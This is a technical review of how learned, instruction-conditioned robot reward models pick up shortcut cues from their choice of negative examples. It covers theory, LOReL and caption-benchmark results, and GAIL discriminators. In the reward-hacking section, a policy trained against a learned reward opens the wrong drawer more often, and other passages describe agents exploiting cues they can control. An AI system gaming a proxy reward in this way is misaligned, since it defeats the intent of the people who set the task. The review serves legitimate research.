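# Shortcut cues that instruction-conditioned rewards learn from their choice of negatives

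## How instruction-conditioned rewards are trained and where their negatives come from

An instruction-conditioned reward is a learned function that takes an instruction in words and an agent's observations, usually camera images, and returns a score for how well the agent carried out the instruction. Researchers use such functions in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase a number called the reward. A common way to build one is to train a classifier to distinguish positives, examples in which the agent carried out the instruction, from negatives, examples labelled "instruction not fulfilled". The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets. If another feature separates them as well as success does, relying on either satisfies the training objective equally well, and an agent that later maximises the score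 may maximise that feature instead.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write the function as $R_\theta(o_{1:T}; c) \rightarrow r_{1:T}$. It takes the observations $o$ from step 1 to step $T$ and the instruction $c$, and returns one real number per step. The learned parameters are $\theta$. Training a policy then means finding the one whose own episodes have the highest expected reward. So the classifier learns from one collection of episodes but later has to score episodes that the policy produces, which change as the policy improves.

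One reason to learn the reward is that a hand-written one would have to be a full interpreter of the instruction language, able to check any permitted sentence against any state of the world. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) points this out with the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which many arrangements satisfy, in different places and orientations, with irrelevant blue blocks lying anywhere. On a real robot, the program would also have to work from pixels. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), the alternatives to a learned reward on real robots are people who label episodes by hand or brittle hand-written rewards that engineers tune by trial and error. Another possible reason to learn the reward is transfer to new environments, where *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara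 and colleagues, 2019) argued that rewards conditioned on language do better than policies conditioned on language.

Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection that many of these models use, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, nearly all of them successful. Tian and colleagues say failures are scarce partly because robot data can be collected only in real time, on hardware that a bad episode can damage. They also attribute the shortage to filtering, since the people who assemble the data sets mostly want them for imitation learning, where a policy copies demonstrations, and so remove the failures. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) likewise reports that failed and near-failed attempts are often thrown away or only coarsely labelled.

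Papers disagree about how expensive failures are to collect. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) calls them easier to generate than successes and fairly cheap to collect, while *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) says they place a great burden on the people who demonstrate the tasks. Both can be right, because robots fail readily, but it is expensive to add failures to a data set somebody else recorded, in the same scenes and with usable labels. Progress labels for a demonstration can simply rise from 0 to 1 with time, but progress in a failed attempt may go up and down, and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes frame-by-frame labels for such attempts as expensive and hard to obtain. Most researchers therefore create at least some of their negatives artificially.

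### LOReL as a worked example

LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning) is a small system, so its parts are easy to see. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) started with 3,000 episodes that another project had recorded while its robot arm was still learning to use a desk with drawers and a cabinet. They paid crowd workers to describe each episode as a command. If the robot tried to pick up a marker and missed, the worker was supposed to write something like "reach to the marker". Under this rule, nearly every attempt counts as a success at something, so the data set contains almost no labelled failures even though the robot often fumbled. About 1,600 episodes remained after the team dropped those in which workers saw nothing happen or could not tell what the robot was doing.

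The classifier $R_\theta(s_0, s, l)$ takes the first image $s_0$, the current image $s$ and the instruction $l$, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for whether the change from the first image to the second fulfils the instruction. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy

$$J(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s_0,s_T,l)\sim D}\big[\log R_\theta(s_0,s_T,l)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s_0',s_T',l')\sim N}\big[\log\big(1-R_\theta(s_0',s_T',l')\big)\big]$$

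where $D$ is the set of labelled episodes, $s_T$ is an episode's last image and $N$ is the set of negatives. (The paper prints the formula without the minus signs, which minimisation requires.) The first term falls as positives score closer to 1, the second as negatives score closer to 0. On the real robot the positives also include pairs with one image from the first quarter of an episode and one from the last quarter, which stretches a small data set.

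Nair and colleagues put two kinds of negatives into $N$. The first kind pairs an instruction $l$ with the first and last images of an episode that has a different instruction. The second kind takes an episode that does belong to $l$ and swaps its images, giving $(s_T, s_0, l)$. They say they swap the images to make the reward capture "temporal progress (as opposed to focusing on spurious visual features)". If all negatives came from other episodes, the classifier could score "open the left drawer" highly whenever an image contained the objects that happened to be on the desk in episodes with that label. A swapped pair has the same images and instruction as its positive, so the classifier can only tell them apart by the order of the images.

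To act, LOReL samples many short action sequences, predicts the resulting images with a learned video model, and executes the sequence whose predicted outcome the classifier scores highest. The team tested the real robot on five tasks, ten trials each, and then repeated the test with one ingredient of the training changed at a time:

| Task | Full LOReL | No reversed negatives | "Do nothing" episodes left in | No extra positives |
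|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 66% | 36% | 26% | 32% |

The averages alone are weak evidence about reversal, because the reward was fragile with so few episodes and every change lowered the average by about as much. The individual rows are more informative. Without reversed negatives, the robot reached for objects exactly as well as before but lost most of its ability to move them, and neither of the other changes had that pattern. This fits the explanation that the classifier had been scoring which objects were present, or where the arm was, and giving little weight to what had changed. But each cell has only ten trials, and the experiment measured the robot's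 success, so it doesn't show which feature the classifier used.

The result was different in simulation, where removing the reversed negatives lowered average success only from 56% to 55%, while removing the negatives with a different instruction lowered it to 27%. Nair and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated data, which had one fixed scene and 50,000 episodes. In a fixed scene, the same objects are present for every instruction, so they cannot serve as a cue. The value of a source of negatives therefore depends on what varies in the rest of the data. Removing the different-instruction negatives also made the training data much easier to fit but the resulting reward worse, an early sign that high classifier accuracy does not guarantee a good reward.

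### Six sources of negatives

Suppose a robot faces a table with a red block and a blue one, and the instruction is "lift the red block". An example of failure can come from any of these sources:

- A *mismatched-instruction negative* pairs the sentence with a real episode of something else, such as the arm lifting the blue block. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, keep the episode and draw a different instruction for it at random, which they call fake conditioning.
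- An *agent-rollout negative* is whatever the policy in training just did when told to lift the red block. It counts as a failure even if the block went up. Bahdanau and colleagues draw all their negatives from a constantly refreshed buffer of such attempts, an idea they adapted from generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to tell an agent's behaviour from an expert's and its output becomes the agent's reward. A classifier in this double role is a *discriminator*.
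- A *truncated negative* is a successful lift that stops early, with the gripper closed on the red block and the block still on the table. Żołna and colleagues train a separate "done detector" on demonstrations cut short in this way.
- A *reversed negative* plays a successful lift backwards, so that the red block sinks to the table. Zhang and colleagues reverse only a part: the video runs forward to a random frame and then back for a few frames, as if the robot had grasped the block and dropped it. They train the model to output falling progress over the rewound stretch.
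- A *natural failure* is a recording of a real attempt that went wrong, say with the gripper slipping off the red block. The million-trajectory data set behind Robometer includes some, from policies running on their own and from collections made for failure detection.
- An *artificially perturbed failure* starts from a success and damages it, for instance by rerunning the lift in a simulator with a gripper that never closes. *AHA* (2024) does this systematically, altering key moments of simulated episodes according to seven failure modes.

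The kinds of negatives are less distinct in practice. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) perturbs actions in a simulator, but nobody can rerun a real robot's recorded episode with a different grasp. For real recordings, it either rewrites the instruction, which gives a mismatched-instruction negative, or replaces the final image with the first one, so that nothing seems to have happened. *FailureGen* (2026) avoids this limit by using a video-generating model to transfer the motion of recorded failures into the scenes of successful episodes. In a preliminary test, adding the generated videos raised a failure detector's average precision from 0.41 to 0.51.

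Many systems mix sources of negatives. Robometer, for example, combines natural failures, rewound videos and episodes of other tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, explains that a mixture might be needed because each way of making negatives teaches a different distinction. A video played backwards stands in for a dropped object, but a real drop happens forwards in time, and a model trained on perturbed episodes can learn the artefacts of the perturbation.

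### Shortcut cues and labelling errors

A *shortcut cue* is a feature that separates positives from negatives in the training data but isn't what makes an attempt succeed. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. An *instruction-independent cue* is one that a classifier can read from the episode alone. For example, if every truncated lift is shorter than every complete one, a classifier can tell them apart by length without using the instruction. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they designed ReWiND. They marked only the first frame with its position in the video, because if every frame had been marked, the model could have predicted progress from the position and ignored the image.

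A *mislabelled success* is an attempt that fulfils the instruction but is labelled as a negative. Many papers call this a "false negative", which is confusing because the error is in the label and the classifier may be right. Agent-rollout negatives include more mislabelled successes as the policy improves. Żołna and colleagues describe the extreme case of a perfect agent, where the discriminator can reduce its loss only by relying on incidental features of the expert's demonstrations. Mismatched instructions also produce some mislabelled successes, when two differently worded commands mean the same thing. Reversed episodes do too. A stapler that moves in a video also moves when the video is played backwards, so LOReL's reversed pairs for "move the stapler" were partly mislabelled. The robot still did better on that task with the reversed pairs than without them.

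A *false positive* is a high reward for an attempt that does not fulfil the instruction. One important kind is a high reward for a *wrong-object failure*, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name, such as lifting the blue block. Tian and colleagues note that false positives are hard to measure with successes alone, because such data do not contain the outcomes that would be wrongly rewarded.

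*Reward hacking* here means that a policy raises its learned reward in ways that do not achieve the intended task. The formal definitions are stricter. The first, given by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, requires that optimising the imperfect reward leads to poor performance on the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward lower than a base policy already earned. The looser sense is more useful for robots. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against Robometer to open a particular drawer. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and its rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Because task success improved, this does not count as hacking under the base-policy definition, even though the policy had clearly learned unwanted behaviour.

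### Cues the agent cannot influence, and cues it can

The harm a shortcut cue does depends on whether the agent can change the cue. In some mismatched-instruction negatives, for example, the instruction mentions a red block but the scene has none. Żołna and colleagues observe that the first image already gives such a negative away, so the discriminator can give a low reward whatever the agent does. Conversely, if there is a red block on the table, the score may already be high before the arm moves. The policy can't exploit or learn from a reward that its actions don't affect.

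If the classifier uses such a cue alongside real signs of success, the damage is milder in principle. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) studied rewards that are the sum of a part the agent affects and a part it cannot. They proved that a policy optimal for the first part is also optimal for the sum. The second part still usually slows learning, because it adds variance that the agent needs more trials to average out.

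The problem is worse because a classifier's output is not a plain sum of its evidence. Suppose the classifier adds up its evidence and maps the total to the range 0 to 1 with the logistic function, and a lifted block contributes +2 while a block left on the table contributes −2. The scores are 0.88 and 0.12. If the room's lighting, which the robot cannot alter, contributes −6, the scores become 0.018 and 0.0003. Success still ranks first, but the gap has shrunk from 0.76 to less than 0.02, which ordinary noise can hide. Bahdanau and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the output exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so under their rule both attempts would receive 0.

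An agent can exploit a cue that it can control. If the instruction is to lift the red block but the classifier rewards any block leaving the table, lifting the blue one also earns reward, and training will make the policy do it more often wherever that is easier than lifting the red one. Whether the agent can control a cue depends on the agent and its surroundings as much as on the classifier. For example, an agent can control episode length if it decides when to stop, but not if every episode lasts 30 steps. A cue that was harmless on one robot can therefore become exploitable on another without any change to the reward model.

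The evidence on these cues starts with mathematical analysis of what each kind of negative lets a classifier learn. Controlled experiments follow, in which researchers planted a cue, swapped the negatives or varied episode length. The remaining evidence comes, in order, from training-data ablations in large robot reward models, tests of finished models on fixed recordings, and the behaviour of policies trained against the reward.

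## What a classifier can learn from each kind of negative, in theory

A little algebra gives the best possible classifier for any collection of positives and negatives. Its output for an input depends only on how common that input is among the positives compared with the negatives. Each source of negatives changes this comparison, and therefore which cues are useful.

Let $\tau$ stand for an episode and $c$ for an instruction. Write $p_+(\tau,c)$ for the density of the pair among the positives, $p_-(\tau,c)$ for its density among the negatives, and $\pi$ for the share of training examples that are positive. If the classifier outputs $D$ for this pair, the pair contributes

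$$-\,\pi\,p_+(\tau,c)\,\log D \;-\; (1-\pi)\,p_-(\tau,c)\,\log(1-D)$$

to the expected cross-entropy loss. A perfectly flexible classifier can choose $D$ separately for every pair. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero and taking logarithms gives the optimal *logit*, the log-odds of "positive":

$$\log\frac{D^*(\tau,c)}{1-D^*(\tau,c)} \;=\; \log\frac{p_+(\tau,c)}{p_-(\tau,c)} \;+\; \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

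The examples below all assume equal numbers of positives and negatives, which makes the last term zero. The result is standard. For instance, *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) treats estimating a density ratio and estimating a class probability as the same problem.

The formula does not include task success, so a shortcut cue can raise the score as much as success can. Training also leaves the classifier's output undefined at points that never appear in the data, and a policy in training may well reach such points. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks, derives the same optimum and avoids this problem by assuming that both densities are above zero everywhere.

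### Pairing episodes and instructions at random

The simplest way to make mismatched-instruction negatives is to draw an episode and an instruction independently from the data set. The negatives then have density $p(\tau)\,p(c)$, the positives have the joint density $p(\tau,c)$, and the optimal logit is

$$\log\frac{p(\tau,c)}{p(\tau)\,p(c)} \;=\; \log\frac{p(c\mid\tau)}{p(c)}$$

This is the *pointwise mutual information* of the episode and the instruction, which is positive when the two occur together more often than by chance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives this result for paired data in general. It also shows that InfoNCE, a loss that trains a model to pick an item's true partner from a list of candidates, has the same optimum up to a term that is equal for all candidates.

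Random pairing is attractive because every episode appears exactly as often among the negatives as among the positives, and so do its lighting, its length and the robot in it. A classifier that used only the episode would be right half the time, so no cue that is independent of the instruction can help on its own.

The score, though, measures how much more likely an annotator is to attach this sentence to this episode than to an average one, which is close to success but not the same. If an episode always gets the same sentence, the ratio is $1/p(c)$, so a perfect attempt scores 0.99 when its instruction makes up 1% of the data but only 0.67 when it makes up half. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found the same denominator in a related setting, where a model scores how likely an action is to lead to a goal. They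 point out that it doesn't affect the choice of action, since the goal is fixed while the agent chooses. The same is true for a fixed instruction, but the denominator matters when someone compares scores across instructions or applies one success threshold to all of them.

A classifier also learns little about failure from random pairing. In a data set of filtered demonstrations, every episode succeeded at something, and the negatives are the same episodes paired with other sentences. An episode in which the gripper slips off the red block appears in neither set, so both densities are zero and the formula is undefined. The network's output for such an episode is an extrapolation. The LOReL data of Nair and colleagues are a partial exception, because a missed grasp labelled "reach to the marker" becomes a realistic failure when paired with "pick up the marker".

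### How the substitute instruction is drawn

If instructions are drawn independently, an episode will sometimes be paired with its own instruction and the pair labelled a negative. Żołna and colleagues forbid such pairs in fake conditioning. This removes the mislabelled successes but can introduce a different cue, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a data set has only two instructions, "open the drawer" for 90% of episodes and "close the drawer" for 10%. The text is then "open" in 90% of positives. Each negative must pair a video with the other instruction, so the text is "open" in only 10% of negatives. A classifier that ignored the video and labeled every example with "open" as positive, and the rest as negative, would be right 90% of the time.

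If the substitute is instead drawn independently at the original frequencies, the text is "open" 90% of the time in both sets, which removes the cue. But a negative then keeps its original instruction with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, so 82% of the negatives are mislabelled successes and a perfect success detector would be only 59% accurate. The optimal scores would still rank successes above mismatches for each instruction, with correct openings at 0.53, correct closings at 0.91 and mismatches at 0. Forced mismatches avoid this loss of accuracy and contrast, so the best classifier is perfect, but an easy rule is nearly as good.

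LOReL reverses this design by pairing a given command with an episode that has a different one. In the drawer example, this keeps the text balanced but leaves the video unbalanced, because openings make up 90% of the positive episodes and 10% of the negative ones. A classifier can therefore reach 90% accuracy by checking only whether the drawer opens, without using the instruction. This cue is arguably worse than the text cue because the agent can control what happens in the video but not the text. A reward for opening drawers would teach a policy to open the drawer even when asked to close it.

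The effect is smaller with more instructions. Suppose there are 100, one of which makes up 20% of the data while the rest are equally common. If the substitute is equally likely to be any of the other 99, a text-only classifier can reach about 60% accuracy. If the substitute is instead drawn from the other 99 in proportion to their frequency, accuracy falls to about 52%. If all the instructions are equally common, the text gives no cue. Instructions may be roughly equally common in Żołna and colleagues' gridworld, where sentences come from filling a template with colours and objects.

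### Negatives with machine-written text

A text-only cue can also come from how the sentences are written. The best evidence is from tests where a model has to choose between a photograph's real caption and an altered one. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined several such tests whose wrong captions were made by rules that replace, swap or shuffle words, which yields phrases like "olives and grapes inside a plate". The researchers gave the captions alone to two models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten test tasks, one of these models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits an image.

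The same team looked at what happens when such captions serve as training negatives, which is the case that matters for rewards. They fine-tuned CLIP with and without them, and tested the results both on rule-made captions and on new ones that a language model had written to be fluent and plausible:

| Extra negatives in training | Accuracy on rule-made captions of the same type | Accuracy on fluent captions |
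|---|---|---|
| None, tested on replaced words | 77.1% | 84.8% |
| Replaced words | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| None, tested on negation (fluent test: added details) | 61.2% | 85.6% |
| Negation | 99.5% | 85.8% |

After training on captions with an inserted "no" or "not", the model got almost everything right on the old test, but its score on the new one didn't change, as one would expect if it had learned to reject the word "not". The comparison is loose, however, because the new test's fluent captions contain no negation, and the nearest category is added details. The comparison for replaced words is cleaner because both tests have that category. The gain there shrank from 17 points on the old test to 3.5 on the new one, so most of it didn't carry over.

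To make the new test fair, Hsieh and colleagues scored each pair of captions with the two blind models and discarded examples until neither caption had an advantage on average. Both models then scored about 50%. But in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a different blind model on captions and fine-tuned it on the collection that the real captions came from. It scored 82.4%, against 72.9% for a CLIP model that had the images. Some of the advantage comes from length. A wrong caption that adds an object or attribute is longer, and it can be identified more than 90% of the time from a language model's total likelihood for the sentence.

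Udandarao and colleagues also tested the filtering. The grammar model used to filter the examples scored 52.7% on the filtered set, as intended, but two models from the same family scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and an unrelated language model scored 79.5%. Balancing the data against one model evidently leaves cues that other models can detect. Udandarao and colleagues recommend instead drawing the correct and incorrect captions from the same source.

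Other responses change the structure of the test. *BiVLC* (2024) adds an image for each wrong caption, so that each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption in different words, and *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) prefers this benchmark, arguing that differences in wording alone no longer reveal the answer. New images can introduce new cues, though. Udandarao and colleagues warn that computer-generated images are easy to tell from real photographs.

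The same lesson applies to robot data when the positives keep the wording of human annotators and a program writes the instructions for the negatives. Guardian's rewritten instructions may be an example. None of these caption studies tested a robot reward, so they show only that the risk exists. One design avoids both text-only and episode-only cues by using two episodes with different instructions as positives and swapping their instructions to make two negatives. Each instruction and each video then appears in one positive and one negative. Some successes would still be mislabelled as negatives, when the two instructions are paraphrases of each other.

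### Agent rollouts

With agent-rollout negatives, the instruction is the same on both sides and the episodes come from different sources. If demonstrator and agent receive each instruction equally often, the optimal logit is $\log p_E(\tau\mid c)/p_\pi(\tau\mid c)$, where $p_E$ describes the demonstrator's episodes and $p_\pi$ the agent's. Any difference between the two belongs in this ratio. To separate success from the rest, let $y$ record whether the attempt succeeded and $g$ be some irrelevant feature. The ratio for these two features splits into

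$$\log\frac{p_E(y\mid c)}{p_\pi(y\mid c)} \;+\; \log\frac{p_E(g\mid y,c)}{p_\pi(g\mid y,c)}$$

In the first case, there is no second term, the demonstrator always succeeds, the agent succeeds with probability $s$, and the two are otherwise indistinguishable. A successful episode then scores $1/(1+s)$ and a failed one scores 0. Mislabelled successes alone therefore reduce the reward for success as the agent improves, from 0.91 at $s=0.1$ to 0.53 at $s=0.9$, but they don't push it below the reward for failure.

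Now suppose that the gripper in the demonstrations has a different colour from the agent's. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) introduced this difference deliberately. The second term is minus infinity for everything the agent does, so its successes and failures both score 0. Training would move towards a classifier that uses gripper colour because its accuracy stays at 100%, while the accuracy of a perfect success detector falls as the agent improves. The success detector gets every demonstration right but misclassifies the agent's successes, so its accuracy is $1 - s/2$. This is 100% when the agent always fails, 75% when it succeeds half the time, and 50% when it always succeeds.

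Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the mistake is to call the rollouts negatives at all. They treat them as an unlabelled mixture, a share $\eta$ of which are successes. If the agent's successes look like demonstrations, then demonstrations can stand in for them, and the loss on the failures follows by subtraction:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}\big[-\log(1-D)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{rollout}}\big[-\log(1-D)\big] \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[-\log(1-D)\big]$$

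This corrects the labels on average without anyone labeling episodes. But it assumes that the agent's successes look like demonstrations, which is false if the agent's gripper differs from the demonstrator's. The subtracted term is then computed only on episodes with the demonstrator's gripper, so nothing offsets the pressure to score the agent's successes as 0. Xu and Denil set a minimum for the estimated loss on failures. Once the estimate reaches that minimum, separating the two data sets further brings no benefit, which might limit the damage. They report that their approach largely eliminates the discriminator's overfitting to irrelevant features.

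The method also needs a value for $\eta$, which is unknown and rises as the agent improves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which applies the idea to a fixed collection of robot episodes, sets it to 0.5 throughout. If the true share of successes, $s$, is larger than $\eta$, minimising the loss without the floor gives a successful episode a score of $\eta/s$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $s=0.9$, that score is 0.56, hardly better than the 0.53 without any correction.

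### Combining negatives

Mixing sources of negatives can force a classifier to use more than one feature. The earlier invented example with a red and a blue block shows how. The instruction names one block, and every demonstration lifts that block. The table below gives the accuracy of some simple rules in this setting. The truncated negatives stop after the gripper has closed on the correct block. The agent succeeds half the time and otherwise touches nothing.

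| Source of negatives | "The named block is in the gripper" | "Something was lifted" | Both together | Gripper colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched instructions | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Truncated episodes | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Half of each | 75% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Agent rollouts | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

If the only negatives are mismatched instructions, the classifier can separate the classes without detecting whether a block left the table, since one did in every example. It can ignore the instruction if the only negatives are truncated episodes. Both features are necessary only when the two kinds of negatives are mixed, because using either one alone then fails on a quarter of the data.

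Adding agent rollouts to the mixture makes the gripper cue useful to the classifier again. Suppose rollouts make up a third of the negatives and 60% of the rollouts succeed. One training example in ten is then a success mislabelled as a negative, so the correct rule is 90% accurate, and checking the gripper's colour as well raises accuracy to 100%. This gain grows as the agent succeeds more often.

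The example also assumes that both blocks are always on the table. In a large pooled data set, the substitute instruction will more often come from a different scene and name an object that is missing from the video. Then "the named object is present" separates positives from mismatched negatives as well as "the named object is in the gripper" does. Adding the rule "something was lifted" also rejects the truncated episodes, so the two rules together are 100% accurate. But if the instruction names the red block and the robot lifts the blue one beside it, both rules hold and the classifier accepts a wrong-object failure.

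More data of the same kind won't show which rule is right, because the rules give the same answer on every training example. Mismatched pairs from scenes that contain both objects do help, because the faulty rule gets them wrong. If such pairs make up 2% of the training data, the faulty rule is still 98% accurate, so training penalizes it only weakly, and an ordinary accuracy figure would hardly reveal the problem.

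### Which of several sufficient cues a network learns

When two rules fit the training data equally well, the density ratio does not determine which one a network will learn. Theory from contrastive learning, where a network learns to place related images close together and unrelated ones apart, supports this. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, consider images made from several independent features and say that a network *suppresses* a feature if the distribution of the network's outputs is the same whatever value the feature has. They prove, for uniformly distributed features and unlimited negatives, that some networks reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while suppressing a given feature, and others reach it while fully distinguishing that feature. So a network can rely on a shortcut even when training has fully minimized the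 loss.

Their second result is that when hard negatives, which closely resemble the positive, always share certain features with it, every network that minimises the loss suppresses those features. The theorem is about image similarity, not instructions, but the second row of the table above follows the same logic. Truncated negatives share the object with their positive, so the classifier learns about completion but not about which object to choose.

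Robinson and colleagues also trained networks on artificial images, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Across 33 networks, a lower loss went with better recognition of colour but worse recognition of shape and texture. When they made the negatives harder, recognition of shape and texture improved and recognition of colour got worse. Harder negatives changed which features the networks kept, but did not make them keep all three. This supports mixing easy and hard negatives, and is a reason to doubt that replacing easy ones with hard ones always helps.

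In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute the choice between equally good solutions largely to gradient descent's tendency to find simple ones. They prove that, in a linear model, some solutions with the lowest loss keep the relevant feature, but the one with the smallest weights drops it if the model's output has too few dimensions and irrelevant features vary more. They then added random bits to photographs as an irrelevant but easy feature. Widening the network raised its accuracy on ten kinds of object from 34% to 77%, presumably because it now had room for both features. However, a second theorem shows that if the random alterations used to make positive pairs disturb the relevant feature more than the irrelevant one, the solution with the smallest weights drops the relevant feature at any width. Both theorems are about linear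 models, and whether gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest weights in this kind of problem is still in dispute.

Mixing negatives from different sources can itself create a shortcut cue. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) studies document search, where some negatives are existing documents and others are machine-written. It says a model has a *source-dependent shortcut* whenever its score for a negative carries information about where that negative came from. The concern is reasonable, but the definition seems too broad. If the machine-written documents really are less relevant to the query, a perfect model would score them lower, and its scores would indicate their source without any shortcut. For robot rewards, it is more useful to check whether the score depends on the source among attempts that are equally far from success.

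A complete list of the available cues would not tell us which ones a network will learn, because ease of learning depends on the network as well as the data. Robinson and colleagues call colour an easy feature because a linear classifier could read it from an untrained network with random weights. We cannot tell from the data alone whether a video model will more easily detect that a red block is on the table or that it is in the gripper.

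## Experiments with planted visual cues: telling the demonstrator from the agent

When the negatives are agent rollouts, an optimal discriminator uses every consistent difference between the demonstrator's episodes and the agent's, whether or not it matters to the task. Trained networks might not do this, so researchers have tested them, in one case by deliberately planting differences. Nearly all these experiments train a separate reward for each task and give the discriminator no instruction.

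The central problem also affects instruction-conditioned rewards. The demonstrator and the agent receive the same instructions, so gripper colour remains just as useful for telling them apart when the instruction is added to the input. But a single-task experiment can't show whether a reward ignores its instruction. It also lacks mismatched-instruction negatives, which gripper colour can't help identify.

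### How generative adversarial imitation learning works

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the method, GAIL for short, for cases where someone has demonstrated a task but nobody has written a reward for it. It starts with the demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator $D$, and repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts for a while, and the system records the states $s$ it reaches and the actions $a$ it takes.
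2. The discriminator's parameters move in the direction that increases $\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$, so that $D$ approaches the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon label the two sides the other way round, which changes nothing of substance.)
3. The policy takes a reinforcement-learning step with the discriminator's output as its reward. A common choice, which *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives as its example, is $-\ln(1-D(s,a))$. This reward is never negative, so it can also favour longer episodes, a separate effect from the visual cues here.

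Ho and Ermon define a policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. They proved that, against the best possible discriminator, this procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's, apart from an optional bonus for randomness. The divergence is smallest when the two measures are identical, and $D$ is then 1/2 everywhere. The objective does not include task success, and minimising the divergence requires the policy to match everything in the observation.

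GAIL worked well in Ho and Ermon's tests, which covered nine simulated control problems. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. Ho and Ermon had trained the expert policies in the same simulator, so expert and agent had the same body and surroundings and differed mainly in behaviour.

With camera images and human demonstrators, the discriminator can tell the demonstrator from the agent by cues irrelevant to the task. Żołna and colleagues suggest that such cues may be a worse problem in robotics than in image generation, because an image generator controls every pixel, while a robot can't control the room's brightness or where the objects stood at the start. The discriminator also relies on these cues more as the agent improves, because success becomes less useful for telling who made the attempt.

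### Gripper colour and irrelevant blocks

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (TRAIL), Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to lift, stack and insert objects from camera images. People steered the arm through 100 demonstrations of each task. The discriminator received single frames without the actions. The simulator gave one point for every step at which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode. These points served only to evaluate the imitating agents.

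The first planted cue was the gripper colour, which differed between the demonstrations and the agent's episodes. With this difference, GAIL got worse at lifting a block, even with random changes to the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. TRAIL, the paper's modified version of GAIL, still learned the task and outperformed the demonstrators.

The second experiment left the gripper unchanged and added a blue and a green block to the table, next to the red one the robot had to lift. This created no systematic difference between the demonstrations and the agent's episodes. But 100 demonstrations contain only 100 starting arrangements, and Żołna and colleagues report that the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising them. GAIL then failed at a task it could otherwise learn. Behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions and uses no discriminator,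 did about as well with the extra blocks as without them, so the blocks had not simply made lifting harder.

Two further tests support the memorisation account. In the "seeded" version of the task, the agent's training episodes started from the block positions in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the agent. The extra blocks were still on the table, and the evaluation still used ordinary starting positions. GAIL did much better than before, but this is not conclusive, because starting where the demonstrators started may make learning easier for other reasons. The second test is more direct, and used 25 new demonstrations that were kept out of training. GAIL's discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, which means it classified the new human demonstrations as the agent's. TRAIL's discriminator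 scored both sets about equally.

Testing on held-out demonstrations is easy, but it can only reveal cues that the discriminator has memorised from particular recordings. New demonstrations with the same unusual gripper would still score highly. Collecting more demonstrations has the same limitation, because it makes starting positions harder to memorise but doesn't remove a consistent difference in colour.

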